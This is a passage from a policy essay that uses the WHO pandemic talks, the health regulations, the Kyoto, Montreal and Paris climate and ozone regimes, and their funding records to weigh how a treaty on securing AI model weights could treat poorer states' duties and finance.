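The talks on a pandemic agreement at the World Health Organization (WHO) tested whether CBDR could be extended from environmental law to a shared danger that spreads through the places least able to contain it. States set up the negotiating body in December 2021, in recognition of what WHO (2023) called the "catastrophic failure" of the international community to show solidarity and equity during the COVID-19 pandemic. This concern for equity made the talks a promising place for CBDR.

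The phrase appeared in some drafts and not in others. Azzariti and Morich (2023) compared the June and October 2023 drafts, and Greenup (2024) compared those of March and April 2024, both in *Thematic Text Comparison*.

| Draft | How the principles dealt with unequal capacity |
|---|---|
| 2 June 2023 | Three options, including "Common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" and "Common responsibilities and different capabilities" |
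| 16 October 2023 | "Recognition of different levels of capacity" |
| 7 March 2024 | "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" |
| April 2024 | "recognizing different levels of capacities and capabilities", within the principle on solidarity |

The principle was in dispute early on. When an earlier version of the text went out to member states, International Business Times reported that countries could remove many paragraphs in later talks, including the one about responsibilities. The October 2023 wording called for support to countries with capacity needs, but only "within means and resources available". CBDR returned in March 2024, when Health Policy Watch's *New pandemic agreement draft lands and finally text based negotiations can begin* listed it among the new draft's guiding ideas, but it was gone again by April.

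The argument for common but differentiated responsibilities had also changed since Rio. The June 2023 option that contained the full phrase described unequal development in the control of disease as "a common danger", and said that parties with more capacities and resources relevant to pandemics should therefore bear more responsibility. It kept the climate principle's basis in capability but left out its basis in contribution to the problem, as it did not claim that rich states had caused pandemics. It also asked better-equipped parties to do more without saying that the others could do less. A similar clause on AI model weights would support help for a poorer state's site without lowering the site's security level.

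A plain statement of fact replaced CBDR. From April 2024 the preamble recognised that differences in development give the parties different capacities and capabilities, and described unequal development in controlling disease as a common danger that requires support through international cooperation. The same recognition appears in WHO's *Pandemic Agreement Draft Reflecting progress up to 10 May* (2024) and in its later working text dated 21 February. If a tribunal read such a preamble as the seabed Chamber read the law of the sea, the preamble would not lighten any party's obligations, because it is not a specific provision on what a party must do.

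Meanwhile, the drafts had tied the obligations themselves to national capacity. Greenup's comparison shows that the March 2024 draft had the parties commit to strengthening prevention and surveillance while taking national capacities into account. The April draft required each party to develop and implement national prevention and surveillance plans "in accordance with its capacities". The phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" disappeared from the principles, but a qualifier with more direct legal effect stayed in the text.

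Anyone negotiating a weight treaty should look for such qualifiers. "Each party shall protect covered weights to SL4" is a uniform duty. "Each party shall protect covered weights to SL4 in accordance with its capacities" may require only SL2 of a poor state, even if the treaty never mentions CBDR. In a plan for clean water and disease surveillance, the qualifier lets a country start with what it can afford and improve from there. In a rule on securing a dangerous model, it would make the weights easier to steal from a poorer country.

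### What happened when equal duties came without money

The International Health Regulations, which WHO's member states revised in 2005, show the risk of giving rich and poor states the same duties. They require every state to have certain core capacities to detect, assess, report and respond to disease outbreaks. States had until June 2012 to develop these capacities, five years after the regulations entered into force.

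Most states missed the deadline to meet the requirements of the International Health Regulations. The regulations allowed a two-year extension for states with a justified need and a plan, and a further one in exceptional circumstances. Many states took extensions. When Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014, most governments still had not reported that they met the requirements. A WHO review committee concluded in 2016 that the failures in the Ebola response came from not implementing the regulations, rather than from the regulations themselves.

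The health regulations were weak on funding. Building laboratories and training epidemiologists is expensive, but states were to help each other raise funds only "to the extent possible". The poorest governments had the same deadline as the richest and no assured way to pay for meeting it. The climate convention is stronger here because it obliges developed countries to provide finance.

A weight treaty that simply required SL4 everywhere could go the same way. A government that had spent years on its own model would be unlikely to delete it when a deadline passed, and other states would find it awkward to punish a poor country for failing to buy security they had declined to fund. After a few extensions, several copies of model weights might still be badly guarded despite the strict standard.

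The comparison with the health regulations is limited because a state can usually choose whether to hold covered weights but not whether to have infectious diseases. The regulations also required a network of laboratories, clinics and border posts across a whole country, while a weight security duty would apply to particular sites, so donors could count them and estimate the cost. The record of the health regulations is therefore most worrying for the few poorer states that already control a copy of covered weights and want to keep it.

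The record also does not show that a lighter duty would have worked better. If the regulations had required only half the laboratories, more governments would have met the requirement by 2012, but an outbreak in a district without a laboratory would have spread just as easily. Similarly, if a treaty accepted SL2 from poor states, nearly all of them might comply, but the lower requirement would improve the compliance figures more than the security of model weights.

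Even the compliance figures were hard to trust, because governments assessed their own capacities. WHO introduced joint evaluations with outside experts in 2016, but these were voluntary. A treaty on weights would need outside inspection from the start. A government has little reason to report that its own site falls short, and a theft may go unnoticed until someone uses the model.

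## Choosing between a lighter, a later and a self-set duty

Most states missed the deadline in the health regulations, so the drafters of a treaty on model weights might prefer to accept from the start that poorer states will not manage the same duty at the same time. Environmental treaties have allowed for this in several ways. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for listed rich states, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave developing states extra years to comply, and the Paris Agreement let each state set its own target.

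### Binding targets for listed states only

The 1992 climate convention gives extra duties to countries it lists by name. Article 4(1) applies to all parties and requires, among other things, inventories of emissions and national programmes to limit climate change. Article 4(2) applies only to the developed countries and former communist economies listed in Annex I. They promised policies that aimed to return their emissions to 1990 levels, in wording too loose to enforce. Under Article 4(7), how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on whether developed countries provide the promised money and technology.

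At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for the listed states and to introduce no new ones for anybody else. This decision, the Berlin Mandate, led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which 38 countries accepted caps on their emissions for 2008 to 2012. The caps added up to roughly 5% below the 1990 level. China, India, Brazil and South Korea had no cap.

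In July 1997, before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel opposing any protocol without scheduled commitments for developing countries. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, complaining that it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India.

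Canada ratified the protocol and then emitted far more than its cap. It gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the capped period ended, so Canada never had to pay for its excess.

The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol did better than its reputation suggests. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, checked the final emissions data for the 36 countries that took part fully. Only Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland emitted more than their caps allowed. Their combined excess was about 1% of the yearly emissions under the caps, and they covered it through the protocol's trading mechanisms, for example by buying credits for cuts made elsewhere. All 36 countries therefore complied, and they beat their combined target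 by 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

Most of that surplus required no effort. Industry in Russia, Ukraine and much of eastern Europe had collapsed after 1990, so their caps were well above what they would have emitted anyway. Shishlov and colleagues put this "hot air" at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. They also estimated that the surplus would have been 1 billion tonnes smaller if the United States and Canada had taken part. The group would still have met its target if only one of these things had changed, but together they add up to 3.2 billion tonnes, so it would probably have missed the target if both had.

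Kyoto may also have pushed some emissions to countries without caps, which is known as carbon leakage. Shishlov and colleagues did not measure this effect but warned against neglecting it. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006, but its economy was growing fast for reasons that had little to do with Kyoto. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined caps in the second round, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created that round entered into force on its last day, December 31, 2020.

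A weight treaty built this way would copy Kyoto's weaknesses but not the option to pay for emissions cuts elsewhere, which made Kyoto's compliance figures possible. Austria could use that option, but a state whose site reaches only SL2 cannot buy the missing protection from a state at SL5, as the five-site example showed.

The hot air has an equivalent here too, because most states hold no covered weights and would comply from the first day. If 160 states joined and only ten held covered weights, compliance would be 94% even if all ten guarded their weights badly. Compliance figures for weights should therefore count sites rather than states.

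Leakage would also be faster. Moving a steel plant takes years, but a company can copy a model to a data centre in an exempt country in hours or days if the chips are already there.

Canada's exit suggests that the drafters of a treaty on model weights may also want a state's withdrawal to take effect only after it has removed its covered weights or returned them to the developer. Otherwise, the state might keep a copy of a dangerous model under no rules at all. The resulting harm could be more sudden than the gradual harm from a state that leaves a climate treaty and keeps emitting.

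The Senate's resolution asked for specific commitments from developing countries within the same period. It did not require equal numbers for rich and poor countries, so a smaller cap could have satisfied it. States that must bear the full duty may therefore find a total exemption the hardest kind of differentiation to accept.

### More time for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Article 5 lets a developing country delay compliance by ten years if it uses less than 0.3 kg of the main controlled substances per person a year. A separate fund helps these countries pay for the change.

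In practice the gap for CFCs was 14 years rather than ten. In 1990 the parties agreed that developed countries would stop using them by 2000 and developing countries by 2010. Two years later the developed countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996, but the 2010 deadline didn't change. Before then, developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999 at the average for 1995 to 1997, halve it by 2005 and cut it by 85% by 2007.

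The Montreal Protocol's later deadlines for developing countries worked well on the whole. Every member of the United Nations joined the protocol, developing countries reported that they had almost entirely stopped producing and using CFCs by 2010, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. This is the best evidence that a later duty can bring everyone to the same standard.

Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has not been perfect. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that the concentration of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, was falling more slowly than it would have if nobody were making it. Emissions had been rising since about 2012, after the final deadline for ending production. In 2019 scientists traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, using measurements from South Korea and Japan. A campaign group had already reported that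 Chinese foam manufacturers were using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell.

The scientists could detect this because CFC-11 mixes into the air and drifts past measuring stations in other countries. Nothing similar would reveal that a data centre had missed its deadline for reaching SL4.

The harm done during a delay also differs between CFCs and weights. CFCs that a developing country released in the 1990s thinned the ozone layer slightly and temporarily, and the parties could estimate the damage in advance. Waiting to secure weights risks a permanent loss, and the cumulative chance of that loss grows with each year of delay. The table uses the illustrative figures from the five-site example, which are a 20% yearly chance of theft at a weak site and 1% at a site that meets the standard.

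| Length of the delay | Chance of at least one theft at the weak site | Chance at a site that meets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 year | 20% | 1% |
| 2 years | 36% | 2% |
| 5 years | 67% | 5% |
| 10 years | 89% | 10% |

If the weak site has a 20% chance of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft over ten years is about 89%. The real yearly chance may be much lower, especially if no capable thief is interested in the site, but even 5% a year gives a 40% chance over ten years.

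Copying the ten-year period has a more basic problem. The 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months suggests that a covered model often needs guarding for less than two years. If a poorer state has ten years to meet the standard, every model it holds in the early years will stop needing protection before the deadline, so the delay exempts those models completely. CFC-11, by contrast, was as harmful to the ozone layer in 2010 as it had been in 1987.

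A long delay would also give companies a reason to place copies of their weights in countries whose deadlines were still years away. The Seabed Disputes Chamber similarly feared that mining companies would seek out sponsoring states with lenient rules. The Montreal Protocol's delay rewarded higher consumption, because it based developing countries' 1999 CFC limits on their consumption between 1995 and 1997, so a country that used more in those years got a higher limit.

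These objections concern the duty to guard the weights and matter much less for a government's other duties. If a state with no covered weights takes five years to pass a licensing law and train inspectors, nobody can steal a model from it in the meantime, provided that no covered weights arrive before the inspectors are in place. The drafters could give the state as long as it needs to build a regulator, but bar it from licensing a site until it has one or an international body agrees to do the job.

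### Targets that states set for themselves

The Paris Agreement of 2015 abandoned Kyoto's division between states with and without emissions caps. Article 2(2) keeps CBDR and respective capabilities but adds "in the light of different national circumstances" to the 1992 formula. This wording lets a state's responsibilities change as its economy does.

Each party to the Paris Agreement must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years, and decides for itself what goes in it. Article 4(3) provides that each new pledge will go beyond the last one and reflect the party's highest possible ambition. Under Article 4(4), developed countries should continue to take the lead with absolute targets that cover their whole economies, and developing countries are encouraged to move towards such targets over time. The text that negotiators brought to the final session in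 Paris had "shall" instead of "should" for developed countries. The American delegation objected because a binding target might have needed the Senate's consent, and the secretariat read out the change to "should" as a technical correction.

Self-set targets attracted many states. By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had submitted pledges for the latest round, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya. The draft projected warming of about 2.6 °C if countries carry out their plans in full, down from more than 4 °C in some projections made before the Paris Agreement. Cheaper solar panels and batteries account for part of that fall, so it is not all due to the agreement. Olive Oil Times' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* reports a United Nations Environment Programme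 warning that the world is on course for 2.8 °C this century, well above the agreement's limit. Although the treaty's form suited American politics, President Trump initiated a second withdrawal in 2025, and the United States stayed away from the Antalya talks.

Even inadequate climate pledges do some good, because every tonne that a country avoids emitting helps a little. A self-set duty for weights would let each state choose its own *L*, and a state that considers only its own losses will often choose a low one. Suppose that 5% of the $10 billion loss from a theft would fall on the host state. Raising its site to the full standard would reduce its own expected loss by about $91 million a year and cost $100 million, so the state would not make the improvement, even though it would reduce the world's expected loss by about $1.8 billion a year. Most poor states would bear much less than 5%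 of the loss.

The Paris Agreement lets states set their own pledges and relies on publicity to discourage weak ones. Anyone can read the pledges and embarrass a government whose plan is feeble. But a public list of the security levels each state had chosen for model weights would also show thieves where protection was weakest. Keeping the list secret would avoid that but remove most of the outside pressure to aim higher. The agreement's five-year cycle is also too slow for models that may need protection for only a year or two.

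Self-set commitments on AI already exist, including for security. In 2023 leading American developers made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights, and several developers choose their own security levels in their published safety policies. At COP31 the Turkish presidency and the UN's telecommunications agency launched a pledge for governments and companies to limit the environmental cost of AI and use it for climate action. According to The Rio Times' *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026), the pledge's objectives are "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and "create no new obligations", and companies that endorse it must choose at least one commitment from its annex. If a treaty on securing model weights worked like this, a government could choose to train some inspectors and leave the ministry's servers unprotected.

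### Flexibility with a reason and an end date

The Paris Agreement differentiates between countries more precisely in its reporting rules. Article 13 requires parties to report their emissions and progress, but gives flexibility to developing countries that need it because of limited capacity. The parties settled the details in Katowice in 2018. For example, a country normally has to report seven greenhouse gases, but one that uses the flexibility can report three, plus any others that its own pledge covers. Its analysis of its largest sources also has to cover only 85% of its emissions, rather than 95%.

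In return, the country must identify the rule to which it applies the flexibility, briefly explain what it lacks, and estimate when it will have fixed the problem. It decides all this for itself, and the experts who review its report may not question whether it needed the flexibility. The least developed countries and small island states can even report whenever they choose.

The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. By June 2025 a UN climate official had counted 103, including 67 from developing countries, according to Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025). Sustainability Magazine's *COP30* uses a slightly different count of 66 developing countries and reports that 47 of them (about 71%) used at least one flexibility, particularly for inventory coverage and projections of future emissions. The other 19 could have asked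 for leniency and didn't, so the option did not become the normal rule for everyone eligible. The number of reports had reached 140 by November 2026, nearly two years after the deadline.

It is harder to say whether the flexibility helped. The Partnership on Transparency in the Paris Agreement's *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Report* (2025) found that countries struggled to collect and report the information despite it, but UNFCCC (2026) records that a group of developed countries saw significant progress in developing countries' capacity to report. Developing countries also received support. The secretariat ran 17 support events in the first five months of 2025, and international funds paid for much of the work, so nobody can separate the effect of the lenient rules from that of the assistance.

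The discretion given to the poorest countries and small islands had a more visible result. By June 2025, about a fifth of them (15 of more than seventy) had reported, compared with roughly two-thirds of other developing countries. The countries with discretion have fewer staff and might have been late under any rule, but officials in a busy ministry have little reason to prioritize a duty that their state can perform whenever it likes.

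Extra time suits the paperwork of a treaty on model weights far better than the protection itself. A country that leaves four gases out of its greenhouse gas inventory can add them in the next report, but it cannot recover a model that was stolen while the country was still hiring guards. A state might have extra time to set up a complete register of computing sites, to pass a law on vetting staff, or to produce its own annual assessment instead of relying on foreign auditors.

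Even there, a drafter should change the Paris version. Inspectors would need the power to check whether the capacity is really missing, because a government that wants to avoid inspection could otherwise claim that it has no inspectors. The treaty body should set the end date, or at least approve it. The government should explain its lack of capacity to the treaty body in confidence, since a published statement that a country has nobody able to monitor its data centres would help a thief.

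### What COP31 left undecided

COP31 ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall political agreement, so the Paris wording of the climate principle stands. States had arrived with opposing ideas about who should now do more, and the drafts show how far apart they were.

The first full draft appeared on 16 November and had 144 paragraphs. Down To Earth's *COP31* explains that it was a compilation of proposals, not an agreed text. In the version UNFCCC published, one paragraph acknowledged the historical responsibility of developed countries and linked the present situation to their past emissions and broken commitments. The next recognised that capabilities and responsibility "are evolving" and welcomed larger contributions from more actors as their capability grows, but only "on a voluntary basis". Even if the parties had adopted it, that paragraph would not have required more from countries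 that had become rich since 1992.

The draft of 19 November still contained CBDR, but its opening section included neither paragraph. The negotiators also changed a sentence about the carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes 1.5 °C. On 16 November the sentence said that developed countries' past emissions had used up about four-fifths of the budget. Three days later it said that past emissions had used up at least four-fifths, without mentioning whose they were.

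India objected to such changes at the closing session on behalf of the Like-Minded Developing Countries group. Its delegate, Amandeep Garg, said the text diluted developed countries' historical responsibility and did not adequately reflect CBDR, particularly in the paragraphs that introduced new global targets, according to Rediff's *COP31 ends without pact as India flags climate equity concerns* (2026). Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that one target in the final draft was for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035. Such a target doesn't assign the work to particular countries, and India feared that developing countries would end up doing more than their share.

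The agreement collapsed over fossil fuels, however, rather than differentiation. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, and their main complaint was that it did not clearly refer to moving away from fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU and report that many developing countries were willing to accept the text despite its shortcomings. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries.

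Countries adopted 46 narrower decisions, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. One creates a platform to help the least developed countries carry out their climate adaptation plans, so it differentiates between countries by giving some of them help. Chatterjee and Kung add that the parties failed to agree on guidance about the features of national pledges and passed the matter to the next session. Eleven years after the Paris Agreement, states are still arguing about what a self-set target should contain. If states adopted a self-set duty to secure weights and left the details for later, settling those details would probably take longer than most models stay dangerous.

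### Deciding who qualifies

Every form of differentiation needs a rule for deciding which states get it. The climate convention used a list, Annex I, which is now outdated. It largely reflected the 1992 membership of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, plus the former communist economies of Europe. Mexico and South Korea joined the OECD within a few years but stayed off the list. Singapore and Qatar are also outside it, although both are now among the richest countries per person.

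A country has no legal duty to join Annex I when it becomes rich. The parties can amend the list only with the approval of the state concerned, and the few additions have mostly been small European countries that wanted to join. Türkiye, an OECD member, moved in the other direction. It was originally on both Annex I and the shorter list of countries that must provide finance, but it objected for years, and in 2001 the parties agreed to remove it from the shorter list.

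States that have outgrown their category can usually find a reason to stay in it. Olive Oil Times reports that at COP31 the Saudi negotiator argued that Arab countries had contributed less than 2% of historical emissions and that wealthy industrialised countries should bear the main responsibility. The argument relies on past contribution, but the group of Arab countries includes some very wealthy states. A wealthy state that hosted large data centres could similarly argue that it had trained none of the dangerous models stored there, but this would not justify guarding them less.

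The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets members declare themselves developing countries, which gives them longer deadlines and other concessions. Members can challenge particular uses of the status, but there is no income test. South Korea announced in 2019 that it would stop seeking these concessions in future negotiations, and China did the same in September 2025. Both had long been major industrial powers, and they gave up only future benefits. If a treaty on securing model weights used self-declaration, the government with the least secure site could decide whether the strict rule applied to it.

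The UN's list of least developed countries is a better model in some respects. A UN committee reviews it every three years using published criteria for income, health and education, and vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks, so governments do not control their own classification. A country that does well enough at two reviews in a row normally leaves the list after a period of preparation.

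But the list picks out the wrong states for this purpose. It has a little over forty members, most of which have little computing infrastructure. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria are not on it, and they are more likely to hold covered weights within the next few years. Membership could reasonably entitle a state to help automatically, though if only members could get help, the treaty would exclude most of the poorer states whose sites other countries have reason to worry about.

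The Montreal Protocol used a different kind of test. A country's right to the ten-year delay depended partly on how much of the dangerous substances it used, because a small user could do only a little damage in that time. By the same reasoning, the threshold for weights would be zero copies, because only a state with no copies does no harm by waiting.

Assessing each site would avoid most of these difficulties. A state would qualify when it controls covered weights, or has a concrete plan to, and outside assessors find that it lacks something specific the standard requires, such as staff who can monitor a network around the clock. The right would end once the state met that requirement. This test fits the International Court of Justice's view that each state's own circumstances count. India, for example, could qualify for help with one requirement but not another. The test would cost more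 to administer than a list, but there should be few enough sites for assessors to visit each one.

### The device that fits a hazard-based duty

Under a hazard-based duty, *L* depends only on the danger of the model. Kyoto's approach cannot satisfy this duty, because it would give two copies of the same model different levels of protection. A self-set duty does worse, since a state could choose a level unrelated to the danger. Extra time also fails if the weights stay in use at a weak site during the delay, and the table shows this even for a delay of six months.

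The Katowice device can still be used for the duties around the protection of the weights, but not for the protection itself. A state that gives a reason can have a limited period to build its regulator, its register and its laws, while *L* stays the same. In the terms of the previous section, the flexibility applies to *D*, the care that the state takes in supervising, and only above the minimum *D*₀. If a state cannot yet supervise a site at all, another state or an international body has to do so, or the site cannot hold covered weights.

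The harder case is a state that already holds covered weights at a site below the standard when the treaty takes effect. However strict the rule is, the state will need time to upgrade the site, but it can protect the weights in the meantime by taking them out of use. Its engineers could encrypt the file, send the key to another state or to the treaty body, and delete the working copies. A thief would then get a file that was useless without the key. The state would still own its model and could run it again once the site met the standard, which gives it a reason to finish quickly. It could also run the model at a compliant site abroad, if it trusted the host.

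A ministry that depends on the model will resist this and point out that some leading laboratories have not reached the required level either. If the rule applied to everyone, a company in California that was below SL4 would also have to switch off its best models until it reached that level, and its government would be very unlikely to agree. The likely compromise is a transition period for every holder, during which each site must match the security of the model's developer. The weights would be exposed during the transition, but poorer states would not get a lower standard. The length of the transition would depend mostly on how fast the leading laboratories improved.

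## Deciding who pays, and what happens if the money does not come

Whichever transition the drafters choose, somebody has to pay for guards, hardware and trained staff at sites in poorer states. A treaty on model weights could borrow much of the 1992 climate convention's rule on who pays, but the convention's rule on what happens if they don't would let a state leave a dangerous model unguarded.

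### Incremental cost and the excuse for doing less

Article 4(3) of the United Nations climate convention obliges the richer developed countries to give developing countries "new and additional" money. They must pay the full agreed cost of the reports developing countries submit. For practical measures, such as cutting emissions, they must pay the "agreed full incremental costs", meaning the cost of doing what the treaty asks beyond what the country would have spent anyway.

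Suppose a country needs a power station, and a coal plant would cost $500 million while a wind farm with the same output would cost $560 million. The incremental cost is the $60 million difference. The country pays the other $500 million because it needed the electricity anyway. The word "agreed" means that the country and the fund must settle the figure before the fund pays.

Suppose a ministry would have spent $20 million a year protecting its model weights, and the full standard costs $100 million. The incremental cost is $80 million. But the $20 million is only the ministry's own claim, and the ministry receives more if it claims a lower figure. A fund can check the price of a coal plant, but it can hardly check how well a ministry would have guarded its servers without the treaty.

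Under Article 4(7), how far developing countries meet their commitments "will depend on" the promised money and technology. The article also describes development and ending poverty as their "first and overriding priorities". Lawyers disagree about whether "will depend on" sets a legal condition or only makes a prediction, so drafters of a new treaty should avoid the phrase.

The rule does little harm in climate policy because the commitments it qualifies are loose and a country can carry out part of them. If a fund pays for half the planned wind farms, the country avoids roughly half the emissions, and money that arrives later can pay for the rest. Many developing countries divide their Paris pledges into cuts they will make regardless and further cuts they will make if others pay.

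A site that needs $100 million a year for security but gets $50 million has much less than half the protection it needs. The government might buy the fence and the cameras but not hire the night staff who would notice an intruder on the network, and a competent thief would then come at night. If the rest of the money arrived two years late, a site with a 20% yearly chance of theft would have a 36% chance of having its model stolen in the meantime. Under a rule like Article 4(7), the state might not be in breach, and later payment would not undo the theft.

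However, Article 4(7) gives poorer states some leverage, because it is almost the only consequence rich states face under the convention for failing to pay. If the drafters leave it out, poorer states will reasonably ask what they get in its place.

### The record of climate finance

In 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries. The goal counts both public money and the private investment it attracts. The OECD, which tracks the goal at the donors' request, found that they first met it in 2022, two years late.

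| Year | Total (billions) | Public money within the total (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $83 | $68 |
| 2021 | $90 | $73 |
| 2022 | $115.9 | about $92 |
| 2023 | $132.8 | about $104 |
| 2024 | $136.7 | $101.6 |

The totals from 2022 onwards come from the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). Oxfam and CARE's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025) quotes the OECD's earlier figures. Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026) gives the figure for public finance in 2024 and reports that it fell 2.6% from 2023, which implies about $104 billion for that year.

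The parties extended the goal to 2025. In November 2024 they set a new goal to replace it, of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. They also called on everyone, including private investors, to raise the total to at least $1.3 trillion a year by 2035. The first official progress report is due in 2028.

Donors and recipients disagree about what the money is worth. Oxfam and CARE estimated that two-thirds of public climate finance in 2021 and 2022 was loans, mostly without favourable terms. Developing countries will repay $80 billion to $88 billion on the $62 billion they borrowed in 2022. The charities put the real value of that year's finance at $28 billion to $35 billion. They compared this with the full $116 billion, which is a little unfair because that total includes private investment that nobody presented as a gift, but their estimate is also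 well under half of the public money alone.

They were also too pessimistic about 2024. They expected cuts in foreign aid to reduce public climate finance to about $87 billion that year, but the OECD later counted $101.6 billion. The two methods differ too slightly to explain the gap.

Critics also accuse donors of two kinds of double counting. Two institutions that finance a project together might each report the full amount. The OECD tries to prevent this by crediting each institution with a share. Its *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* attributes $50.5 billion of the development banks' $71.3 billion for 2024 to developed countries and the rest to the banks' other members. A government might also count one grant as both ordinary aid and climate finance. Oxfam and CARE estimate that climate projects take up about a quarter of aid budgets, although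 the convention calls for additional money. Careful accounting will not settle that complaint, because the parties never agreed on a definition of climate finance.

A treaty on securing model weights would need to define what counts as a contribution before anyone paid. Otherwise, a donor might count a loan for buying equipment from its own security companies, or relabel a police training programme that it was already funding. The OECD's climate finance total includes export credits, which help a donor's companies sell abroad.

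Delays in reporting what donors have paid would cause more trouble for weights than for climate. The OECD will not have the climate finance figures for 2025 before 2027, and it notes that the ordinary UN reporting rules would leave a gap of three to four years. If a state's duty to secure weights depended on whether donors had paid enough, then by the time anyone could tell whether the state was in breach, the model would probably have stopped being dangerous or already been stolen.

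The money also went mostly to middle-income countries. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, about 7% of the total, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. That is a serious failing for countries facing drought and floods. A similar split would matter less in funding the security of weights, because the poorest countries are the least likely to hold them.

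### The Montreal Protocol's fund

The parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to pay developing countries' agreed incremental costs of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1992 they adopted a list of qualifying costs, including converting factories, closing them early, training technicians and, for a while, higher running costs. The fund pays for the cheapest effective option and deducts any savings, so a refrigerator factory gets a smaller grant if its new production line reduces its energy bill.

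The fund's committee later added limits that a weight treaty could use almost unchanged. It refused to pay for converting CFC equipment installed after 25 July 1995, so that nobody would build a factory just to be paid to convert it. It also reduced each grant in proportion to the share of the factory owned by companies from developed countries. Under a similar rule for weights, a company from a developed country would pay for security at any data centre it owned in a developing country.

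Developed and developing countries have seven seats each on the committee. If its members cannot agree, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set the terms or approve funding alone.

The fund is small, and the parties refill it every three years after a panel of experts has estimated the need. They provided a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). For the next three years, the panel estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was unspent money from earlier periods, the Ozone Secretariat reported. The Secretariat calls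 the package adequate, but it covers only 41% to 57% of the panel's estimate.

Climate finance in 2024 was nearly 600 times what the Montreal Protocol's fund will have per year, yet the protocol has the better record of compliance. Its parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. They have since agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and warm the climate, and almost all have met their initial targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The fund has approved the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries for $174.5 million, or about $1.9 million per country.

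The fund probably deserves part of the credit because it paid for specific results. Under its later agreements, a country promised a reduction by a certain year and received the next instalment after someone verified the last reduction. Russia's experience also suggests that money mattered. The protocol classed Russia as a developed country, so the fund did not cover it, and it missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. Russia closed its plants in 2000, after foreign donors paid for the closure.

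Other factors also helped the Montreal Protocol phase out CFCs. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and had substitutes to sell, and the parties restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Payment did not guarantee compliance, however. The protocol's fund had paid China to close its CFC plants years before scientists traced new CFC-11 emissions to the country's eastern provinces.

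The Montreal Protocol also makes developing countries' compliance depend on the promised help, but its Article 5 sets out a procedure. A country that has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because the help was inadequate must notify the Secretariat. The parties consider the case at their next meeting, and until then they may not start non-compliance proceedings against the country. This is better than Article 4(7) of the climate convention because the country has to say what is missing and the parties have to decide on the case. For model weights, a delay until the next meeting would be far too long unless the model was out of use in the meantime.

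The comparison with Montreal has another weakness. The fund mostly pays once, to change a factory that then needs little further help. Guards need wages every year for as long as a model is dangerous, and the next model needs guards too. If the money fell by 28% from one period to the next, as it did in Kigali, some sites would have to lay off staff while still holding the weights.

A weight fund might also need to be larger. If ten sites in poorer states each needed the illustrative $100 million a year, the bill would be $3 billion over three years. That is more than four times what the Multilateral Fund will have, but still under 1% of yearly climate finance. A weight fund could reduce the risk of cuts by setting aside the whole cost of guarding a model before its weights arrive, which would be $200 million for two years of protection.

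Donors are harder to identify than costs. Developed countries pay into the Multilateral Fund according to the UN's scale of contributions, and China is a recipient. A fund for securing model weights that charged the states where the dangerous models are developed would have to charge both China and the United States. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that AI capability is concentrated in these two countries and that the UN's new AI process cannot bind either of them. A fee on developers for each covered model might be easier to collect, but only if the developers' own governments imposed it.

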